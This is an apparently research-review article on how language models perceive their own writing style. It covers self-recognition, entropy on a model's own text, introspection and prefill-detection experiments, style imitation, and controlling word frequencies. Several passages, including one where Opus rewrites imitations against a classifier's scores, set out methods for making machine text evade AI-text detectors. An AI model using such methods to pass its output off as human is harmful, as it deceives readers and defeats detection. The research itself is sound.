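The judges were much worse at naming the exact version. Fable 5.2 identified it correctly for 64 per cent of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 and the other two strong judges usually named an older model from the same developer.

One explanation is that the web text used to train a new model includes a lot of writing by older models, often with their names attached, but none by the new model, which nobody has used yet. This would explain why the judges can name the older versions but recognise the newer ones only by their resemblance to them. Recognition of human authors follows a similar pattern. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76 per cent of anonymous conference reviews when it rated the reviewer's name as very familiar, and none when it rated the name as unknown.

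The explanation needs one correction, because models do process their own output in training. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model has just written. But those answers aren't labelled as the model's own, and the model keeps changing as training continues.

A judge also cannot name a version it doesn't know exists, even if it can tell that the text differs from that of earlier versions. The exact-version test is therefore weak evidence of how finely models can distinguish styles.

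The results for Opus 5.5 are a better test, because it only had to name its developer. It named Anthropic for 84 per cent of its own 74 texts, its lowest score for any of the 13 models from the three large developers. It named the right developer more often for texts by GPT-6.1 Sol (95 per cent) and Gemini 4 Argon (99 per cent), both released after it. Argon also outperformed Opus 5.5 on Opus 5.5's own texts, naming Anthropic for 96 per cent of them. These results show no sign that Opus 5.5 has privileged access to its own style.

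Lack of exposure cannot fully explain this, since Opus 5.5 had not read anything by the two later models either. Its own prose may have moved further from its family's usual style, as it uses far fewer em-dashes than the previous version. A model that relies on what it learned about older Claude models could easily fail to recognise a text without their habits.

Moonshot's Kimi models provide ambiguous evidence for the exposure explanation. Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 93 per cent of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77 per cent of those by K2.6, but for none by the next release, K3, nearly all of which it attributed to Claude. K3 may have been too new for it to recognise. But the judges may instead have been responding to a real resemblance between K3's texts and Claude's. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training models on Claude's output, and the judges found Claude's dry humour in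 K3's texts far more often than in those of earlier Kimi models.

The best evidence that models lack information rather than the capacity to use it comes from the fine-tuning experiment by St. Amand and colleagues. After training on labelled examples of their own text, the three models generally became better at recognising it in forms of the test they had not trained on. A more direct test would be to show a current model a few pages labelled as its own writing and then ask it to pick out more.

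It is therefore still fair to say that models have limited perception of themselves as individuals. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds something similar outside prose style. Models' descriptions of their own behaviour fit other models about as well as they fit the models that gave them. But the evidence on self-recognition predates the strongest models. Desai and colleagues never asked a model whether it had written a text, and the developer test included no texts by Fable 5.2.

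At least some models can now recognise the style they share with other assistants. For a model trying to write like a person, this is more useful than telling its own drafts from its predecessor's, because it only needs to recognise that no person would have written a draft. However, all these tests used finished texts. A model that can identify machine prose when asked may still not notice it while writing, although *From Simulation to Enaction* finds traces of recognition in next-token probabilities.

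## What a model registers about its own text while writing

While writing, a language model can draw on the text in its context, the activations it computes from that text, and what training has stored in its weights. The context contains its instructions and everything it has written so far. It normally doesn't include the model's other conversations or human text on the same subject to compare the draft with.

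Suppose a model writes "tapestry" at a point where it gave the word a probability $p$ of 0.3, and let $q$ be the share of human writers who would use the word there. The model overuses the word thirtyfold if $q$ is 0.01, but not at all if $q$ is also 0.3. The draft is the same in both cases. The model has to compute $p$ to write, but the degree of overuse is the ratio $p/q$, and $q$ can't be determined from the draft.

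A longer context doesn't solve this, because a model that reread twenty of its own drafts would get only its own rate of using the construction. The detector in the earlier twenty-text example worked because it already had the human rate for comparison.

During training, a base model learns roughly how often people use each word, and the strongest assistants can tell finished machine prose from human prose. It is much less clear that they use any of this knowledge while writing.

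### Surprise and entropy

Researchers have mostly studied what a model registers by measuring how certain it is. The surprise of a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it just before it appeared. Entropy is the average surprise the model should expect from the next token:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

If a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, their surprises are 0.11, 2.53 and 3.91 nats, and the entropy is 0.38 nats. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.09 nats. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty before a token is chosen, so unlike surprise, it doesn't depend on which token comes next.

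### Greater certainty after its own text

*From Simulation to Enaction*, by Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey, reports that post-trained models have three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. The gap is even larger at the median token. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant wrote chat answers, its entropy there was 0.02 nats, or near certainty. On ordinary web text it was 1.74 nats, equivalent to an even choice between about 5.7 tokens.

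That comparison changes the author, the format and the kind of writing at once. To isolate the author, Asvin G. and Lindsey had five assistants from different developers answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then processed all five sets of answers and was most certain on its own. If the rankings were random, this would happen once in 3,125 times. If one set were simply easier to predict, every model should have been most certain on that set.

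The effect grew with model size, from almost nothing at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The gap between chat answers and web text is much larger, so the format and the kind of writing probably account for much of that gap. Llama was also more certain on its own text when it appeared as a user's message or without chat formatting, but the advantage was greatest when it appeared in the assistant's role. Llama's base model showed almost no such advantage on the same texts.

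OLMo 3's developers published the 32-billion-parameter version at several stages of training, so the effect can be traced from one stage to the next. The base model did not have it. After instruction fine-tuning, the model was more certain on its own text, but only in the assistant's role. Preference training extended this to the other two formats, and reinforcement learning, the final stage, widened the gap. Instruction fine-tuning and preference training used fixed sets of answers rather than the model's latest output, so a model can apparently acquire this form of recognition without practising on its own text.

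The models in the five-way test date from 2023 and 2024, and the questions were simple. Outside researchers usually cannot inspect the activations or full probabilities of the leading commercial models, so most evidence of this kind comes from older open ones. The effect grows with model size, so it may be stronger in current models, but nobody has shown this.

### How certainty builds on itself

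One cause of the low entropy is that unsurprising text makes a model more certain about what follows. Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added one token that the model considered anywhere from very likely to unlikely, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. If $H$ is the entropy before the token, $S$ the token's surprise and $\Delta H$ the change in entropy, the results roughly followed

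$$\frac{\Delta H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta.$$

The fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than expected under the model's predictions. In the example with an entropy of 0.38, the fraction is −0.72 for the token with a probability of 0.90, which lowers the model's uncertainty, and about +9.4 for the token with a probability of 0.02, which raises it.

The sensitivity $a$ was similar for the base model and the assistant. The constant $\beta$ was near zero when either model processed web text, but strongly negative when the assistant was about to answer in a chat, which means the assistant became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

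The researchers also changed the activations that represent surprise, and the entropy rose or fell accordingly, which is evidence that the model uses the information. Changing the activations that represent entropy itself had almost no effect, although they were just as easy to find.

In these results, likely tokens reduce the model's uncertainty, which makes the next likely token even more likely. Even the base model's entropy fell steadily when it wrote at a low temperature.

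The loop might also reinforce stylistic habits. Once an answer has opened in the assistant's usual style, the model may become more likely to continue in that style. This is an inference, because the experiments measured entropy and did not count words or constructions. It could also be true of only some habits. Lower entropy, like a lower temperature, generally makes the most likely choices even more likely. A stock opening phrase would probably become more common, but a word that is overused and still seldom the most likely choice could become rarer.

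### Words the model meant to write

A post-trained model also settles part of its answer before writing the first word. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and collected fifty answers to each. In all eight subjects, the post-trained model's choices were more concentrated on one topic than the base model's.

They then inserted the first few words of an answer, called a prefill, which the model had to continue as if it had written them. When the prefill "Haggis is" followed a request to describe haggis, it fitted what the model was going to write. When it followed the request to think of any food, the assistant had probably chosen a different one, and it was less certain for the rest of the answer. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a choice the model had not yet made.

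Llama could often report the insertion when instructed to check, and the researchers tested how it did so. A model stores activations for each word of a question and uses them later. After Llama had finished its answer, the researchers replaced the stored activations for "think of a food" with those for "describe haggis". Llama had reliably detected the insertion in five subjects, with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99. The replacement cut the probability to below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

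The answer's wording was the same before and after the replacement, so its style cannot explain why the verdict changed. Yet in a published transcript from the same experiment, the model justified a correct verdict by writing that its first sentence "seems a bit more poetic than my usual tone". Such explanations may be rationalisations.

The part of the replacement that affected the representations of surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, while the rest changed it completely. Llama's explicit reports therefore did not depend on the surprise signal that made it more certain after its own text. Information can affect a model's probabilities without being available to the model when it answers a question.

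Lindsey found a similar check in Claude Opus 4.1, a commercial model from 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude typically called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the activation pattern for "bread" while Claude processed the original sentence. Claude now called the word intentional more often, and invented reasons for it. Adding the pattern after the inserted answer did not have this effect, which suggests that Claude judges whether it intended a word by comparing the word with earlier activations.

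This test would not detect a stylistic habit. When a model writes "tapestry", its earlier activations made the word likely, so comparing the word with those activations would show no mismatch.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude had to report whether researchers had planted a concept in its activations. It detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best settings, with no false alarms in 100 trials where none was planted. Lindsey suggests that the model may detect activations that are unusual for the context. If so, even a perfectly reliable mechanism of this kind might miss the model's habitual phrases, because they are usual for the model in that context.

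### Sensitivity to another model's phrasing

Some newer models register style when they check whether a text is theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose between everyday alternatives, such as indie games and blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for one of them. The inserted text was the opening of an answer, a fragment of reasoning or a complete earlier reply. It was either written by the model for the experiment or reworded by a different model that kept the same arguments. After answering, the model had to say whether any of its previous text was not its own.

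The rewording made detection much more likely in all three Claude models. It multiplied the odds by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, which would raise a detection rate of 10 per cent to about 34 per cent, and by almost 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, and the four other models hardly ever detected any kind of insertion. The ability therefore varies a great deal between developers.

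Models also rarely mention such a mismatch unless asked. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced earlier replies in existing conversations and had 14 models continue them. Almost none of the responses mentioned the replacement, and those that did all came from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked directly, several models could identify the replaced replies at rates well above chance.

This is the best evidence that a model can notice style in text that appears to be its own, but the model was noticing differences from its own style, not from human style. A language model wrote every reworded text, and a person's rewording would presumably have seemed at least as foreign. A model that revised its drafts by removing whatever sounded unlike itself would therefore remove human phrasing and keep its own habits.

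### What the model would write and what people would write

A model's surprise at a passage, which is low when the model would be likely to write it, does not show whether people would write it too. Both people and the model would be likely to write "Paris" after "the capital of France is", but only the model would be likely to write a stock assistant phrase. The model's surprise is low in both cases.

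Low surprise alone does not make a model treat a text as its own. Asvin G.'s *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* tested this with the same Llama assistant. Llama had very low entropy on famous texts it had memorised, such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, but almost never claimed to have written them, so it must use other information to judge authorship. It also readily claimed summaries written by its own base model, which suggests that it judges whether it could plausibly have written a text.

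The rest of the study tested this judgement when Llama was told to play a character. Llama wrote one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, then judged whether it had written them, both in its default role and as each character. In its default role, it put the probability that it had written the librarian's summaries at 0.89, and the pirate's at 0.05. The more uncertain Llama was on a character's text in its default role, relative to when it played that character, the less likely it was to claim the text in its default role.

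A different rule worked better for the most distinctive characters. The pirate tended to claim a text as its own if Llama predicted the wording with more certainty when playing the pirate than when playing the default assistant. The assistant was a better baseline for this comparison than any of the 22 other characters.

This resembles the comparison a model would need to make to notice its habits, because it compares two sets of probabilities. But the standard here is the assistant, and a model trying to write like a person would need a human standard. The base model is the nearest available substitute, since it stays closer to human rates. Asvin G. tested whether it could serve as the standard when Llama judged texts in its default role or as a similar character, and found that it predicted the judgements poorly.

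The study found correlations in one model's judgements of single sentences, so it cannot rule out that other models compare their own text with human writing. It suggests, however, that learning to predict human writing does not automatically lead a model to make this comparison.

### Habits that a model can describe

Training can give a model information about its habits that no single context contains, because the weights reflect thousands of texts. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model that had learned to make risky choices described its attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking". Another, trained to write insecure code, could state that its code was insecure. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) later found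 that a very small addition to a model's weights is enough to produce such self-descriptions, but that the representations behind them are specific to one domain.

It is uncertain whether this extends to style. "Risk-seeking" describes a consistent tendency, but a model can recognize that it overuses participial clauses only if it also knows how often humans use them.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned hundreds of models to have particular behaviours, some of them verbal habits such as bringing up tidal pools in any context or adding made-up times of day. On their own, Qwen3 models of three sizes described their new behaviour less than 10 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on models whose behaviours they knew. With the adapter attached, models with other behaviours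 described them 37.7 per cent of the time at the smallest size and 77.3 per cent at the largest. Much of the information was therefore already in the models, but they rarely reported it without the adapter.

Even this success is hard to apply to an assistant's ordinary style. Adapters often reported behaviours that a model did not have. They also worked less well on behaviours that were already part of the original model, as an assistant's style is. For two behaviours, the success rates were 22 and 26 per cent when the researchers added the behaviour after training the adapter, but 8 and 10 per cent when it had been in the original model all along. The grading was also lenient. For a model that gave overlong answers, the instructions counted "I have issues with response length" as correct, but a writer who wants to fix the problem needs to know whether the answers are too long or too short.

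Models may describe assistants in general better than they describe themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, which covered nine tests of behaviour but not style, models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated at only 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Knowledge of assistants in general could be useful for style, because assistants from different developers share many habits, but it could also be out of date. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before fine-tuning.

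One could also ask a model directly how likely it is to use a word. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this kind of knowledge in 21 open models by asking which of two words better continued a sentence, or which of two sentences was grammatical, and comparing the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the same text. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. Song and colleagues found no such advantage.

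*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that this conclusion rests on failing to find an effect, which is weaker than evidence that none exists. If the conclusion is right, a model uses separate knowledge to judge language and to produce it. It could then correctly answer that "tapestry" is overused and still give the word the same high probability in its next draft.

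## Asking a model to revise its style or imitate a person

Changing a model's prompt can bring its writing noticeably closer to a particular person's, but trained classifiers can still usually recognise the result as machine-written. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can help only by adding information the model lacks, such as a sample of someone's writing, or by drawing on something the model learned in training but doesn't normally use, such as the usual tone of a Reddit comment.

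### Requests, descriptions and personas

A request to sound human doesn't give the model any new information about how people write. *Triospect* (2026), a study of detectors, uses a typical prompt, which asks the model to make a text more diverse with "varied sentence structures, synonyms, and stylistic nuances". The prompt doesn't specify how often people use any word or construction, so the model has to choose the synonyms by its own preferences. This may be why paraphrasing seemed to add typical AI vocabulary in the experiment by Iyyer and his colleagues.

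Telling a model to avoid a fault helps only if the model can recognise the fault in its own phrases. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B to be original, avoid clichés and leave out ornamental language. The models wrote 1,057 paragraphs, most of them literary fiction, averaging 205 words. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing then made 8,035 edits. Clichés accounted for 17 per cent of the edits, an average of more than one per paragraph. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15 per cent of the paragraphs, and all three models shared such habits. The researchers collected no paragraphs without the instruction for comparison, so it may have had some effect, but many clichés remained.

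The persona that Jones and Bergen had models imitate in their Turing test worked well, but it included precise rules, such as leaving out apostrophes. A general description of a person seems to help much less.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked nine open models to write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. Eight of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and the ninth had 70 billion. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. Random guessing would be right half the time.

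GPT-4o wrote each persona from a user's earlier replies, describing the user's interests, usual topics and way of communicating. With most models, adding this description to a plain request made no difference or made the replies slightly easier to detect. The classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model on every platform. This may be because a description such as "sarcastic" leaves the details of how a sarcastic person writes up to the model, which may exaggerate them.

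### Samples of real writing

Samples of a person's writing show details that a description leaves out, such as punctuation, spelling and usual length. When Pagan and colleagues added ten of the user's earlier replies to the prompt, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 2 to 6 per cent. It fell by another 2 to 10 per cent when they added the user's earlier posts on similar subjects. Both changes helped nearly every model, while fine-tuning had mixed effects.

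The samples helped models imitate some features more than others. Hashtags and emoji had been among the best clues that a reply on X came from a model, but they mattered much less once the researchers used the best set-up for each model. Average word length then became the most useful clue on all three platforms. A model can copy a hashtag from a single sample, but its average word length depends on every word it chooses. Differences in emotional tone also remained.

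The researchers then had each model write 20 replies to every post and kept the one that a second classifier scored as most likely to pass as human. This typically lowered the main classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points, but never to 50 per cent.

As the generated replies became harder to detect, they also became less similar in meaning to the users' real replies. Pagan and colleagues measured this by comparing embeddings, and the median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. When the researchers instead chose the reply closest in meaning to the real one, the median on Bluesky rose to 0.51, but the replies were often about as easy to detect as before.

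They conclude that sounding human and matching human meaning are competing goals, but their own figures suggest a weaker conflict. The most human-sounding of the 20 replies was also the closest in meaning about 5 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. If the two goals competed, this should happen less often than chance. The real reply is also only one of many the user might have written, so a different reply isn't necessarily unfaithful. *Triospect* warns more directly about content, saying that a model rewriting a text in the style of a reference text may add fabricated material.

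### Imitating everyday authors

Famous writers are easier to imitate because a model has probably read a lot of their work. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. For each test, GPT-4.1 summarised one of the writer's texts. The tested model then had to write a text with the same content, using five other texts by that writer as style samples.

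The two judges were GPTZero and a verifier, a program that decides whether the same person wrote two texts. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better than most of the other models.

| Kind of writing | Same author, no samples | Same author, five samples | Judged human, no samples | Judged human, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.9% | 97.4% | 0.4% | 20.5% |
| Email | 86.0% | 96.4% | 1.9% | 54.3% |
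| Reddit | 53.3% | 65.9% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Blogs | 10.4% | 21.3% | 0.8% | 18.7% |

Imitation explains little of the high score for news. The verifier accepted nearly as many articles when the model had seen no samples, so it must have been responding largely to the subject or to the conventions of news writing. Samples doubled the score for blogs, but the verifier still rejected almost four out of five posts.

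A text can also match its supposed author's style and still be recognisable as a machine's. With five samples, the verifier accepted 95 per cent of GPT-4o's news articles, but GPTZero classified fewer than one in a thousand of them as human. The verifier was trained on human texts to tell people apart, so it was unlikely to penalise habits that no person has. GPTZero may be especially good at recognising OpenAI's models, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini may not reflect a real difference in how human their writing is.

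Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made very little difference. Ten samples together contain at least 3,000 words, enough to estimate how often an author uses common words. The models apparently made little use of this information, even though it was in their context.

The researchers also tried giving the model up to the first 50 words of the author's real text. The share of continuations that GPTZero judged human rose for all four kinds of writing, including from 9 to 22 per cent for blogs. Choosing samples of about the same length as the target text had a larger effect on Reddit posts, raising the share from 11 to 52 per cent, but it lowered the share for news and email. A real opening doesn't reliably help, though. In the study by Anand and colleagues, Pangram flagged nearly all the post-trained models' continuations of human openings.

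### Asking the person to edit

People know much more about their own writing than a few samples can show, so they might be able to correct a model's draft themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to do this for texts such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. Each participant wrote two texts unaided and edited four drafts that OpenAI's o4-mini had written from details the participant supplied.

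The researchers measured style with LUAR, an embedding trained to match texts by the same author. Editing moved the drafts towards the participant's own unaided writing more than towards other people's, so the participants were adding something personal. But the edited texts were still closer to the model's writing, and to other participants' edited texts, than to the participant's own unaided writing.

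The participants did not seem to notice this. They rated the texts they had edited just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.244 with the LUAR measure, and so accounted for about 6 per cent of its variation.

Some participants removed em-dashes and words like "dive", which many people associate with AI. Others made purely personal changes, such as replacing "cozy" with "comfortable". Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may look for a few well-known signs and miss the rest, or may not consider the remaining differences part of their style. The measure could also exaggerate the gap, because participants wrote their unaided texts for different tasks than the texts they edited. Still, the result suggests that people, like models, only partly perceive how their own writing differs from a machine's.

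### One sample and a newer model

Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, used the same participants' texts to compare human editing with imitation by newer models. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the details for each task and one of the participant's two unaided texts. They kept the other unaided text for scoring. If $s$ is the average LUAR similarity to that second text, then

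$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{s-0.498}{0.701-0.498}.$$

The unedited drafts from o4-mini scored 0.498, while two unaided texts by the same person had an average similarity of 0.701. The human-edited drafts scored 0.546, Opus scored 0.643 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.649. Human editing therefore closed 24 per cent of the gap between 0.498 and 0.701, compared with 71 per cent for Opus and nearly 75 per cent for GPT-5.5. Opus and GPT-5.5 each scored higher than the human edit on almost four tasks in five.

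The participants had to repair a draft by an older model that had seen none of their writing, whereas the newer models started from scratch with a sample of it. The result therefore doesn't show that the models know people's styles better than people do, and Maier and colleagues describe it as a comparison of two workflows. It also doesn't show how much the sample contributed, because neither newer model wrote without one. GPT-5.5 might have scored well above o4-mini even without a sample.

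A simple classifier trained on the LUAR embeddings still detected the imitations easily. On authors it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.999 for o4-mini's drafts, 0.971 for the edited ones, 0.952 for Opus and 0.931 for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5's imitations were recognisable mostly by their length. A classifier given only the length of each text had an AUROC of 0.880, so a better instruction about length might remove much of the signal. Length was almost useless for recognising Opus's imitations (AUROC 0.517). A classifier trained on Opus's imitations also recognised GPT-5.5's, with an AUROC of 0.913, so the two models probably shared some habits even while imitating 81 different people.

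### Imitating a writer from memory

A model can imitate a person from a name alone if it already knows their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum each one posted in, without any writing samples. They had it write two comments in the style of each account, then showed it each comment and asked who had written it.

The researchers had already asked the model how familiar it was with each account and tested whether it could identify the account from real comments.

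| What Opus 5.5 knew about the account | Accounts | Named from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Familiar, but not identified | 219 | 4% |
| Identified, but not familiar | 31 | 16% |
| Neither | 149 | 0% |

Success depended on how familiar the model was with an account. It claimed to know the accounts in both of the first two groups, but it succeeded 45 per cent of the time when it could recognise their real comments and 4 per cent when it could not.

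The test itself produces part of that difference. A judge that can't identify an account from its real comments would probably fail to identify a perfect imitation too, so the low scores are weak evidence of how good those imitations were. The 45 per cent is more informative, but the writer and the judge were the same model and may have shared a caricature of a user, perhaps including favourite topics as well as style. The experiment shows that the model can use what it remembers about a person when it writes, but not that the result would fool someone who knew the person.

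### When the model is its own critic

A model writes each token without seeing what will follow, but with self-criticism it can then judge the whole draft. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) describes a prompt that has the model decide whether its text sounds human and try again if it doesn't. The draft contains no new information about how people write, so the method can work only if the model is better at judging than at writing.

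A simple calculation shows why the critic's taste matters. Suppose that a share $h$ of the model's drafts contains some habit. The critic accepts a draft with the habit with probability $a_1$ and one without it with probability $a_0$, and the model replaces each rejected draft with a fresh one. Among the accepted drafts, the share with the habit is

$$h'=\frac{h\,a_1}{h\,a_1+(1-h)\,a_0}.$$

If the critic accepts drafts with the habit as often as drafts without it ($a_1 = a_0$), the habit's share of accepted drafts stays the same, however many drafts the critic rejects. Suppose the habit appears in 25 per cent of the model's drafts and 5 per cent of human texts. The critic would have to accept drafts with the habit only about a sixth as often as the others to bring the model down to the human rate. If it accepts them one and a half times as often as the others, the share rises from a quarter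 to a third.

A model acting as critic may share the writing model's taste on some questions and not on others. Language models that judge quality can favour the "not X, but Y" construction, and they often prefer their own output. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested self-criticism in six models on translation, mathematics and writing under set constraints. Repeated revision made the output more fluent but also increased the models' bias towards their own work. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a model's feedback on its own output can be inconsistent, which makes it harder to learn from.

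A model may be a much better critic when asked whether a machine wrote the text. If Claude Fable 5.2 caught its own drafts as often as it caught the fully machine-written texts of Desai and colleagues, and its style didn't change between drafts, it would accept about one draft in 29. It might have accepted that draft only because it failed to detect the machine writing, and another detector could still recognise it. To do better, the model has to change its style in response to the criticism.

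Chakrabarty and colleagues tested separately how well models find faults and how well they correct them. They first had models mark the problematic passages in machine-written paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best models' marks scored 0.46 for overlap with the writers' marks, while the marks of three writers who edited the same paragraphs scored 0.57 for overlap with each other. Showing the models 25 examples of edited paragraphs instead of five did not improve the result.

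Each model then rewrote the passages it had marked in its own paragraphs, guided by examples of the writers' edits. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each paragraph without knowing where they came from. The average rank was about 1.5 for the version a writer had edited, 2.0 for the one the model had edited and 2.5 for the original. Self-editing therefore improved the text, although the models had the writers' examples to guide them.

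The model's edits had the same average rank, 1.99, whether a writer or the model had marked the passages to fix, so finding the faults was not the main obstacle. The models, which dated from 2024, were good at simplifying ornate sentences and deleting unnecessary explanations, but poor at adding specific detail. In one case, a writer revised a sentence to say that a man always left a 22 per cent tip, while the model only paraphrased the original. The writers ranked the edited paragraphs by quality, so the experiment can't show whether they seemed more human.

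A model can revise its writing using outside feedback instead of relying on its own taste. Maier and colleagues took the five Opus imitations that their classifier most confidently labelled as machine-written and had Opus rewrite each one 20 times. After every attempt, Opus saw the classifier's score, where anything above zero counted as machine-written. The average score fell from 3.13 to −0.16, and two of the five texts ended up clearly on the human side. Because Opus was revising to satisfy one classifier whose scores it could see, the rewritten texts might not have seemed any more human to a different detector or a reader.

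## Controlling particular words, punctuation and their frequency

Developers can stop a model from using almost any word or punctuation mark, but making the model use it as often as people do is much harder. Frequency matters because the absence of a common word can also reveal that a model wrote the text.

### Why a ban is easier than a rate

A model can check the rule "never use an em-dash" against the text it is writing, because a single em-dash breaks it. It can't check "use em-dashes as often as people do" this way, because one article with four em-dashes, or none, is compatible with almost any long-run rate. To follow the second rule, the model would need an accurate estimate of the human rate for that kind of writing. It would also need to recognise where an em-dash fits and keep its overall rate close to that estimate across conversations it can't access.

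If people use a construction in one article in twenty, a model that uses it with a probability of 0.05 in each article will match that rate without keeping track of its earlier articles. But a model that always picks the more likely option will never use the construction.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) tested whether models can follow a stated probability. In 100 separate calls, a model was told to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the target was 45 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only twice. It almost never answered "1" when the target was below 50 per cent and almost always did when it was above. Raising the temperature to the maximum had essentially no effect, and seven other models behaved the same way.

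Models did better when a single call asked for several answers, because they could adjust each answer to the earlier ones. With a target of 49 per cent 1s, the first answer was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". Over ten answers the average came close to the target, but the number of 1s varied too little from set to set. At a target of 15 per cent, about 18 per cent of sets of ten should contain three or more 1s by chance, but most models usually gave exactly one. A model that controlled its dashes this way would use nearly the same number in every article, unlike a human writer.

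A language model can state the right proportions and still fail to produce them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it could describe the proportions correctly when asked. In another prompt, they told it to choose option 1 half the time, option 5 half the time, and options 2, 3 and 4 never. It followed the ban on options 2, 3 and 4 but not the even split, choosing option 1 every time.

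Post-training makes models worse at matching a requested distribution. Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the requested distribution and that of an OLMo 2 model's answers at each stage of training. The average distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after instruction fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

A better prompt may not be enough. *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) searched automatically for prompts that would bring a model's next-token probabilities close to a chosen target. Targets with very low or very high entropy were generally easier to reach than those in between. A preference for one of several options usually falls in between, whereas a fixed answer has very low entropy.

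These tests are artificial, because a model writing an essay produces dashes at some rate through its ordinary next-token probabilities, without deliberately randomizing each one. The results suggest only that instructions are a poor way to set that rate.

Training can set a rate more accurately, but it needs an unusual reward. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) began with a small model that gave heads a probability of 67.8 per cent when told that the coin should land heads 0.5 per cent of the time. A reward for correct answers can't fix this, because heads and tails are both valid. Giving every answer in a group the same score doesn't help either, because the paper's training method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, which leaves zero.

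They therefore compared each answer with the others in its group. If $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of the outcome in answer $i$, and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other answers with the same outcome, the reward is

$$A_i=2\big(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big).$$

If a phrase should appear in 5 per cent of answers but appears in 25 per cent of the other answers, an answer that contains it gets a reward of 2(0.05 − 0.25), or −0.4. The reward turns positive if the phrase appears in fewer than 5 per cent of them. Ordinary preference training has no reward term for how often a phrase appears across answers.

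After training, the model's probability of heads was 0.041, much closer to the target but still eight times as high. Sampling error fell by 79 per cent on most of the distributions used in training and by 36 per cent on kinds the model had not seen. Arabi and colleagues found that the size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. By their calculation, a reward based only on whether an outcome was too common or too rare would leave one with a target of 0.1 per cent at about 1.1 per cent. Many overused words are rare in human writing, so the same problem could arise with style. However, all the experiments used limited sets of possible outcomes, and the researchers leave free-form text to future work.

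### Lowering a token's score

A more direct control works while the model is writing and needs no training. Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. Subtracting $b$ from one token's score multiplies its odds by $e^{-b}$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{-b}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $b=2$, a token probability of 10 per cent falls to about 1.5 per cent. The subtraction is the same in every context, so it suppresses "tapestry" in an essay about weaving as well as in one about city life.

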